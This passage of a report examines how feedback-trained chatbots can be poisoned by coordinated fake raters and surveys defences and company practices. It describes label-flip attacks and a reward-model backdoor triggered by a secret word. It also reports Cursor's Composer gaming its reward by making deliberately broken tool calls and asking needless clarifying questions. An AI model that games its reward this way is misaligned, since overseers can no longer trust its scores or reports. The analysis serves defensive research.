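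If 10% of ratings are accidental errors, a real preference of 90% would show up as 82%, and the formula correctly restores it to 90%. But after the carpet seller's attack, 82% of the ratings favour the wrong answer. Because the formula is designed for honest mistakes, it raises that figure to 90% as well, which makes the attack worse by increasing the wrong answer's lead from 1.52 to 2.20 points.

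*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* found the same effect in experiments. The researchers took 160,000 preference pairs based on Reddit posts and reversed 30% of the labels. They chose which labels to reverse either at random, to have the largest effect, or to push the model towards a particular target. They measured how far the trained model's preferences were from those of a model trained on the original labels, so lower numbers are better.

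| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Extra penalty for moving from the reference model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and extra penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trimming is the researchers' own method. The developer estimates the largest number of labels that could be false, $K$, and removes the $K$ pairs whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped, without trying to work out which ones the attacker changed. As in Yang and colleagues' simplified models, each flip has a fixed effect, which here the developer calculates before training. The effect is the same whichever response is labelled the winner, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label.

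The researchers proved that, with $N$ pairs in total and at most $K$ false labels, the error in each training step is no more than

$$B + \frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest possible effect of any pair that remains, and $B$ is the error from discarding good data. The guarantee holds whichever labels the attacker chooses, as long as the developer's guess for $K$ is at least the true number. A guess that is too high throws away more honest ratings than necessary. When the researchers trimmed 30% of a dataset that nobody had attacked, the model ended up 0.018 from where it should have been.

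Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the false labels, along with many good ones, and did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement in that column came from the extra penalty, which makes the model learn less from everyone. Two existing methods designed for changes in the user population did slightly better still, at 0.103 and 0.107.

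Even without an attack, the penalty left the model 0.069 from where honest ratings would have taken it, which is further than 30% random errors moved ordinary DPO. The researchers describe 30% as a severe stress test, and the defences could do more harm than the attack in their tests with smaller attacks. In the carpet example, trimming the 200 pairs with the largest possible effect out of a million would do almost no harm, but few if any of those pairs would be about carpets.

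### Looking inside the reward model

A developer can also look for poisoning in a reward model's internal activity. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this on a reward model whose training data was 10% poisoned, so that a secret word in the prompt reverses its verdicts. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. A classifier based on these features was 92.7% accurate at detecting whether the secret word had reversed a verdict. Using the raw activity instead gave 54.3% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

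Turning down the most affected features restored the correct verdict in 95.1% of the cases with the secret word and left 95.6% of ordinary verdicts correct. This repair doesn't require retraining the reward model, so a developer who discovered a backdoor could respond quickly.

Discovering an unknown backdoor is harder. The researchers already knew the secret word and trained the classifier on examples containing it. The classifier detects prompts that set off a backdoor, not the dishonest ratings that created it. If such prompts were rare, most alarms would also be false. Suppose 100 of a million prompts contain the word, and the classifier is equally accurate on prompts with and without it. It would flag about 93 of the 100, along with roughly 73,000 ordinary prompts. The carpet seller's attack has no secret word, because the false answer is meant for ordinary customers.

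### The price of limiting fake accounts

Researchers on recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on other people's ratings, worked out in the 2000s how much honest information a system must give up to resist fake accounts. Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed in *The influence limiter* that raters should earn their influence. Each rater starts with a small amount of credit. When they rate a film, the system adjusts its prediction of how much another user will like it. If that user later rates the film too, the system raises or lowers the rater's credit depending on whether the adjustment made the prediction better or worse. It limits the rater's influence on the next film so that the harm they can do never exceeds their credit.

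A system is $(n,c)$-robust if an attacker with up to $n$ fake accounts can't add more than $c$ in total to the error in its predictions. The influence limiter achieves this by giving each account a starting credit of $c/n$. It also gives raters who want more influence a reason to be honest, since they can only earn it by rating accurately.

To provide this guarantee, the system ignores most of what new honest raters say until they have built up credit. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater, added up over everything they rate, grows at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. Their paper *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008) proves that no other method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. An informed newcomer looks much like someone rating at random, and a system needs many ratings to tell them apart.

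An example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a useful rating can at most double a rater's credit, and $c$ is 1. With protection against 200 fake accounts, each rater starts with a credit of 0.005 and needs at least eight useful ratings to get above 1. With protection against a million fake accounts, the starting credit is 0.000001 and the minimum is 20. Protecting against 5,000 times as many accounts therefore requires only 12 more ratings from each honest person. Someone who rates thousands of answers would hardly notice, but someone who rates five would have almost no influence in either case.

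*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* also concludes that no useful system can resist an attacker with unlimited accounts, because it would have to ignore everyone's ratings. The guarantee covers only immediate damage, not ratings that do little harm at first but mislead the system's later predictions.

Nobody appears to have tried the influence limiter on a chatbot, where it would have two weaknesses. It relies on the other user's later rating as a check, and a customer who can't tell that an answer about carpets is wrong might confirm it. The seller could also earn credit by rating ordinary answers honestly, then use it all to promote one false answer. People would still ruin their carpets, even though the seller would have done no net harm by the system's measure.

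How much limiting dishonest raters harms honest ones also depends on how a system combines ratings. Yan and Van Roy (2009) found in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* that the common method of copying the preferences of the most similar users can be highly vulnerable to manipulation, while a class of methods they call linear is relatively robust.

### The price of honest reporting

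Real people can also distort a model by exaggerating what they want. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. This limit holds however many ratings a developer collects.

Their median method avoids the limit by assuming more. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features of the responses, such as length or formality. The developer must also be able to adjust the model on each feature independently. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, average satisfaction then falls short of the best possible by at most

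$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of raters and $n$ the number of comparisons that each rater makes. The factor $\kappa$ measures how well those comparisons cover the responses that matter, and a lower value is better.

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second, because the method estimates each person's preferences separately before taking the median. With 10 features, 1,000 raters and $\kappa$ at 1, the first term is 0.1. To reduce the second term to 0.1, each rater would have to make a billion comparisons. The two terms give only an upper bound, and the method may do much better in practice. But the guarantee clearly doesn't apply to the public, most of whom press a rating button no more than a few times. It makes more sense for a small panel of paid annotators.

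### Learning only who won

In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) instead restrict how much a model can learn from its data. The developer makes a slightly altered copy of the model, has users choose between the copy and the best version so far, and keeps whichever gets more votes. Training uses only the winner of each comparison, not the prompts, responses or individual votes.

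An attacker with a few votes can change the winner only when the honest votes are nearly tied, which is rare when many people vote independently. Labiad and colleagues prove that the probability of an attack changing the final model is at most

$$\frac{b\,(2m+1)}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ is the number of votes in each, and $m$ is the number of votes that the attacker can change in each. With 100 comparisons, a million votes in each and one dishonest vote per comparison, the limit is 100 × 3 / 2,507, or about 12%. (If the two versions were equally popular every time, and the attacker could tip each vote whichever way was closer, a direct calculation gives about 15%. The formula therefore looks slightly too low for that extreme case.)

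The protection weakens quickly as the attacker gains votes. With 13 dishonest votes per comparison, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the limit at 12% against the carpet seller's 200 votes would take about 18 billion votes per comparison. However, the formula allows for close contests, and if users clearly preferred one version, 200 votes out of a million wouldn't change the winner.

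The model learns very little this way, because each comparison provides one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. In one test, 1,200 comparisons raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's score on school mathematics problems by 3.9 percentage points, while ordinary training on the same problems raised it by up to 7.9. No users voted in these tests, since the version that solved more problems won, and Labiad and colleagues didn't try to poison the results. Such a method would probably resist the carpet seller, mainly because it can't learn about carpets. If 50 voters in a million care about wool, their votes will almost never decide which version wins, whether they are honest or not.

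### Newcomers and minorities

Since honest people disagree too, a filter based on disagreement removes some of them. A hypothetical filter shows who loses. It removes anyone whose ratings differ from the prediction more than half the time. A typical honest user disagrees with the prediction 30% of the time, while an honest user from a minority with different tastes disagrees 60% of the time. If each rating is independent, the filter would remove them with these probabilities:

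| Ratings given | Typical honest user | Honest user with minority tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 31 | 1% | 87% |

The problem is temporary for newcomers with typical tastes, because the filter becomes more accurate about them as they rate more answers. People with minority tastes become more likely to be removed as they rate more, because the filter detects a real difference in taste and classifies it as dishonesty. Raising the threshold would spare more of them but also let more trolls through.

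In the WildChat sample, most users preferred expert-level answers. A filter that learned mainly from these users could remove many of the ratings that would have taught the model how to write for beginners. People who wanted simpler answers, whom personalisation is supposed to help, would then find the chatbot less useful and might stop rating it.

Honest users who arrive as a group, such as speakers of a small language who organise to correct a chatbot, look even more suspicious. Like the carpet seller's accounts, their accounts are new, and their ratings agree with each other and disagree with the existing model. The studies above don't report which kinds of honest users their filters removed, so nobody knows how much such filters would harm honest users in a real product.

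Methods that don't filter anyone can still disadvantage minorities. Suppose 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer formal answers, with a strength of 0.1, and 40 strongly prefer informal ones, with a strength of 1. Informal answers would please raters more overall, by 40 points to 6, but a median rule would choose formal answers because the median rater slightly prefers them. The rule ignores how strongly raters feel, which prevents the 40 from gaining by exaggerating but also discounts strong preferences held for good reasons. Kleine Buening and colleagues' result that the median approaches the best outcome can't hold when opinions are split like this.

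A developer could instead give minorities extra weight. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, propose a version of preference tuning that sorts raters into groups and trains against the least favourable mix of them. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\max_{\omega}\ \sum_g \omega_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the loss for group $g$ and $\omega_g$ is its weight. The weights can differ from the groups' actual shares only up to a set limit. Training therefore puts as much weight as the limit allows on the group that the model serves worst.

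Small groups also make the result less certain. Jian and Yang give a bound on how far the trained model can be from the ideal one. This bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings from that group.

Protecting small groups can also help an attacker. Suppose the limit lets a group's weight rise by ten percentage points, and the system treats the carpet seller's 200 accounts as a group. They make up 0.02% of the ratings, and the model matches their ratings less closely than any other group's. Their weight could then rise to 10.02%, about 500 times their real share. A developer would have to check that a group was genuine before protecting it, which is the problem the filters failed to solve.

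### Identity checks, reputation and agreement across groups

Developers could reduce the burden on honest raters by finding out more about raters than how often they disagree. Identity checks, such as asking for a phone number or a passport, make fake accounts more expensive. Resnick and Sami's result implies that these checks also help newcomers. If checks cut the number of accounts an attacker could plausibly get from a million to 200, an honest rater in the earlier example would need eight useful ratings instead of 20 to build up credit.

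Identity checks exclude people who have no suitable documents or don't want to link their identity to private conversations. Those people may well have different needs from everyone else. Checks also don't stop a company from telling 200 real employees how to vote, and attackers who need only a few hundred accounts may still be able to afford to buy verified ones.

Raters can earn a reputation over time without revealing who they are. The main drawback for minorities is that raters are usually judged by whether they agree with the majority. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) shows that a reputation system can avoid this. It considers a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other, and proposes a system that limits the harm from each malicious or incompetent member. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once,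 even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Each user's loss doesn't depend on the number of users, and it grows more slowly than the number of dealings they have.

In a chatbot, this would mean judging raters by how useful their ratings are to people with similar tastes. Speakers of a small language could build a reputation with each other without having to satisfy everyone else. This suits personalisation, where different groups can get different answers. It helps less with questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as the one about wool, because someone still has to decide which group's reputation counts.

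For shared facts, a developer could require agreement among raters who usually differ. Suppose past ratings divide the 50 honest carpet raters into 30 who like short answers and 20 who like long ones. Both groups prefer the right answer, by 27 to 3 and 18 to 2, so the model learns it. If the seller's 200 accounts all have histories that put them in the first group, that group now prefers the wrong answer by 203 to 27, but the second group still prefers the right one, so the model doesn't change.

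The seller has failed to teach the model the false answer but has stopped the honest raters from teaching it the right one. If the model was already recommending the seller's product, blocking the correction may be all the seller wants. With more effort, the seller could build up 100 accounts of each kind. The wrong answer would then pass the test, winning by 103 to 27 in one group and by 102 to 18 in the other. The requirement doesn't prevent an attack, but it makes one slower and more expensive because each account needs a believable history.

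Honest minorities would also find it harder to correct the majority. If most people believe something false about a medicine and a small group of pharmacists knows better, the pharmacists' ratings alone can't change the answer. Speakers of a small language would gain even less, because the raters who usually disagree with them may not be able to read the answers.

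## How developers have set the balance in products

Developers who train on user feedback have to decide who may give it, which signals count, how many users each update reaches, how fast the update ships and what can block its release. Meta and Cursor have described their choices in some detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly publish policies on how they may use feedback, and disclose much less about how they actually use it.

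### Meta's heart reactions

Meta could have trained its chatbot on several signals. Han and colleagues chose the heart reaction partly because people who used it tended to come back. They checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first use. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. This doesn't prove that people give hearts to good answers, since those who enjoy chatting may both press hearts and return.

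The reward model, trained on a million examples to predict hearts, scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. The team also had it score ten other versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts from live users. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone and style.

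This weakness gives some protection against the carpet seller. A reward model that barely distinguishes true answers about wool from false ones would probably pass on little of the seller's influence, though it might still learn to favour a brand name. Corrections from honest users would have equally little effect.

Han and colleagues do not describe any screening of raters. Their reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. The team tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, saw little improvement and left the data mostly unfiltered, including adversarial examples. To compensate, they relied on a separate safety score from a model trained to penalise harmful content. That model would presumably not penalise a bad product recommendation if it were politely worded.

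Meta tested two versions against an unchanged chatbot. The Love score had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in the other, or about 9% and 23% of the total weight.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
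| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is fairly certain, but the smaller gain could be from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one user may have sent many of them. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

At the higher weight, the chatbot began saying goodbye for no reason. People often use a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. When a user typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye after every message. The version with the lower weight didn't repeat its farewells, but both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the unchanged one.

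Han and colleagues preferred the lower weight, and suggest that a future version could count the Love score only when a response is already helpful. A farewell in the middle of a conversation would then get no credit for its Love score. They also propose checking the Love score before each release. However, if users had corrupted the reward model by giving hearts dishonestly, a chatbot trained on its scores would probably pass that check. The team recommends combining the check with tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, which don't depend on hearts.

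### Cursor's faster updates

Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub's coding assistant in 2022 used a separate filter that scored suggestions using 11 features of the situation, such as the programming language, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself not to make suggestions that were unlikely to help.

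The training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't show how users would respond to the new one. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects data on which suggestions people accept, adjusts the model and releases it again. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

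The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, but its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came from showing users fewer suggestions they would have ignored.

Composer uses a similar process that takes about five hours. In Cursor's account from March 2026, Jackson and colleagues report a live comparison for Composer 1.5 in which edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and responses came 10.3% faster. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to the signals that Cursor trains on, so some improvement in them was likely whether or not the code got better. (Cursor has since released a successor, which Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes as built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.)

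Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally threw out training examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

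Both tricks worked because they avoided the penalty for a bad edit. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 and anything else scores 0. If Composer has a 40% chance of success, attempting the edit earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so a broken call or a question scores better.

Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as bad examples. For the second, it changed the reward to stop the number of edits from falling, but didn't publish the new formula. In the simple example, a penalty of 0.3 points for each question would make editing the better choice at a 40% chance of success. Asking would still be better below 35%, so the model would still ask about some requests that really are unclear.

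Before each release, Cursor runs automated tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench, and holds the new version back if it does significantly worse. At one release every five hours, an attacker who degraded the model gradually over ten updates would need about two days.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and will object if they don't get it. Their complaints alert Cursor to each attempt to cheat.

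The two cases only partly support this, because live use supplied the evidence but staff at Cursor still had to look for it. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the model never received that feedback. Cursor caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring. Composer could even have improved its results by asking more questions, because if it skipped risky edits, a higher share of the edits it did make would stay in the code.

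Cursor's account covers cheating by the model but not dishonest feedback from users. Coordinated raters would defeat the safeguard more easily than a cheating model would, because they want the bad behaviour and wouldn't complain about it. Honest users could expose the attack only if they could see the fault.

Suppose a group accepts every suggestion that uses a particular software package. Other programmers will delete the package and complain if it crashes, and their reactions will counteract the group's influence on the model. But if it works while secretly copying passwords, they will probably keep it, and their honest feedback will strengthen the attack. Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour of an edit, while a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Hillel and colleagues also found that insecure code was the easiest behaviour to plant.

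Cursor's claim is therefore plausible for faults that programmers notice quickly, if enough honest users encounter them. The fast cycle lets Cursor correct a mistake the same day, but it also lets an attacker find out within a day whether an attempt worked and adjust the next one.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let consumers keep their ordinary conversations out of training, but this choice does not cover conversations that users send in as feedback.

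OpenAI trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. It excludes temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history. A version of the policy on OpenAI's main website, dated 13 March 2026, didn't mention that feedback is an exception to the opt-out, so someone who had opted out and read only that version could have pressed a rating button without realising what it shared.

OpenAI lets each business customer decide whether members of its organisation can share feedback. If the organisation switches sharing on, members see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a page for trying out models, and can click it to send OpenAI the conversation so far. This narrows the group of possible raters, though a dishonest business could still switch sharing on.

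In 2025, Anthropic asked consumer users to choose whether their chats could train its models (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Existing users had to decide by 8 October to continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users agree and for 30 days if they decline. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms permit training unless the user turns it off.

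Conversations that Anthropic flags for safety review can also help train the models its safety team uses, whatever the user has chosen. This resembles Meta's use of hostile conversations from BlenderBot 3 to improve its safety filter, and it doesn't require trusting a hostile user's ratings.

*Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found that, as of 8 November 2026, Google's Keep Activity setting was on by default for adults with personal accounts. The setting both saved users' chat history and allowed Google to train on their chats. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reports that Google is separating the two, so that people can keep their history without contributing to training. Training is off by default under the new settings, which Google planned to introduce worldwide over the following weeks.

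In its rules of 26 October, Google said that when someone with Keep Activity off gave feedback on an answer, it received both that answer and the last 24 hours of the person's chats, including uploaded files. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. McNeal's article mentions no change to this exception for feedback.

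Opting out could make some attacks easier, because attackers will always leave training on. In the carpet example, suppose the 50 honest and 200 dishonest signals are follow-up messages rather than ratings. If 80% of the honest users opt out, only 10 honest signals remain, and the dishonest share rises from 80% to 95%. The exceptions for feedback limit this problem, since honest users who have opted out can still press a rating button. But those who value their privacy may avoid the button once they learn how much it shares.

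### Permission and practice

The clearest evidence of how companies use feedback in practice comes from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and from the published experiments at Meta and Cursor. Anthropic's and Google's policies allow them to train on feedback, but don't cover how much they use or what effect it has had on a model.

Google says its human reviewers read a selection of chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If feedback worked only this way, the carpet seller's thumbs-up would send a false answer to a reviewer rather than directly teach the model to repeat it. But Google also says it uses feedback to develop machine-learning technologies in general, and doesn't say whether a rating can become a training label without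 a reviewer's agreement.

None of the three companies explains in its policies how it screens ratings for coordinated abuse. Google says it processes chats partly to detect fraud and abuse, but doesn't connect this to ratings. The companies may well have defences they keep private, since publishing the details would help attackers, and Google has dealt with dishonest feedback in Gmail. But outsiders can't tell how much influence one account can have on a chatbot, how many ratings a company rejects as suspicious, or whether it has ever found a campaign against its models.

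Privacy rules can also make screening harder. Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations, even though those conversations could help identify a dishonest rater. Removing the IDs also makes it harder to undo an attack discovered later. If Anthropic found 200 fake accounts a year after they had rated answers about carpets, it might not be able to pick out their ratings. A random code for each rater would solve this without revealing names, but it would also let the company link all of one person's ratings. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention such a code.

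### Watching feedback as it arrives

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose that companies monitor the flow of feedback for signs of an attack. One of their examples is a travel assistant that learns which flight providers people like. An attacker uses a network of automated accounts to give five stars whenever the assistant picks a fraudulent provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one. They suggest looking for:

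- feedback that arrives in bursts or at fixed intervals, which suggests a script;
- a sudden shift in ratings, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region or range of internet addresses;
- one customer or source that supplies most of the data on something;
- less safe answers that earn higher rewards than safer ones.

The paper argues for monitoring but doesn't test it, so it doesn't show how many attacks these checks would catch or how often they would give false alarms.

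A rough calculation suggests that watching for bursts could work if the developer tracks alarms over many weeks. A 400% rise means five times the usual number. Suppose a developer sorts ratings into 100,000 topics, each of which normally gets one rating a week. If ratings arrive at random, a topic will get five or more in any week about 0.37% of the time, so honest users would set off roughly 370 alarms a week. If the carpet seller spread the 200 votes over a year, the wool carpet topic would average about five ratings a week and set off an alarm in about half of all weeks.

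One such alarm would be hard to tell from the 370 false ones, but repeated alarms on the same topic would stand out. Over eight weeks, chance alone should produce three or more alarms on fewer than one of the 100,000 topics, and the seller's votes would probably cause at least three. The developer would have to compare each week with a period before the attack, because the seller's votes would soon become part of a moving average. Real feedback is also less regular than this, since a news story about a dangerous product could lead hundreds of honest people to rate answers about it. Eight weeks is a long time to wait, because Cursor could release about 270 versions of Composer in that time.

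A developer could delay using feedback until it had time to check it. A delay of a few weeks would matter little to a company that releases a new model every few months. But Cursor would lose much of the benefit of its method, because Jackson and colleagues found live training noisy even with fresh data and expect older data to make training harder.

Checking for a shared origin would catch a careless attacker, but not one who bought accounts in many countries. It could also flag speakers of a small language who live in one region. The developer would have to run the check before removing the link between ratings and accounts.

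Comparing safety with reward has a different weakness, which is that it can raise false alarms. Han and colleagues generally found a trade-off between their Love and safety scores, with no sign of a coordinated attack. An alarm that sounded whenever less safe answers earned more hearts would have gone off constantly at Meta. A developer would do better to look for a sudden change in the relationship between the two scores.

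Implicit feedback needs its own checks. Zhang and colleagues describe a coding assistant that learns which software libraries to recommend from reports of whether the code ran successfully. An attacker could falsely report that a secure library had failed and a malicious one had worked. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the reports that users' software sent with those the company received. This would reveal tampering in transit, but not a false report that originated on the attacker's own computer. Cursor's signals also come from software on users' computers, and its published account doesn't describe how it verifies them.

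### The five choices compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the company's published policy or account leaves the point open.

| System | Who gives feedback | Signals | Reach of an update | Speed | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot trained on hearts | Chatbot users | Hearts | Users in the live trial | One to two days of training | Helpfulness and safety scores, live trial |
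| Cursor Tab | Programmers who use it | Accepted and rejected suggestions | All Tab users | 1.5 to 2 hours per round | Not stated |
| Cursor Composer | Programmers who use it | Edits that stay, dissatisfied messages | Users of Cursor's Auto setting | As often as every five hours | Automated tests, monitoring |
| ChatGPT | Consumers, and businesses that opt in | Ratings, conversations | All users of the model | Five major GPT-4o updates in about a year | Automated tests, expert testers, live trial |
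| Claude | Consumers | Ratings, and chats if the user allows it | Users of future models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini | Consumers | Feedback, reviewers' suggestions, and chats if settings allow it | Users of future models | Not stated | Human review of feedback; other checks not stated |
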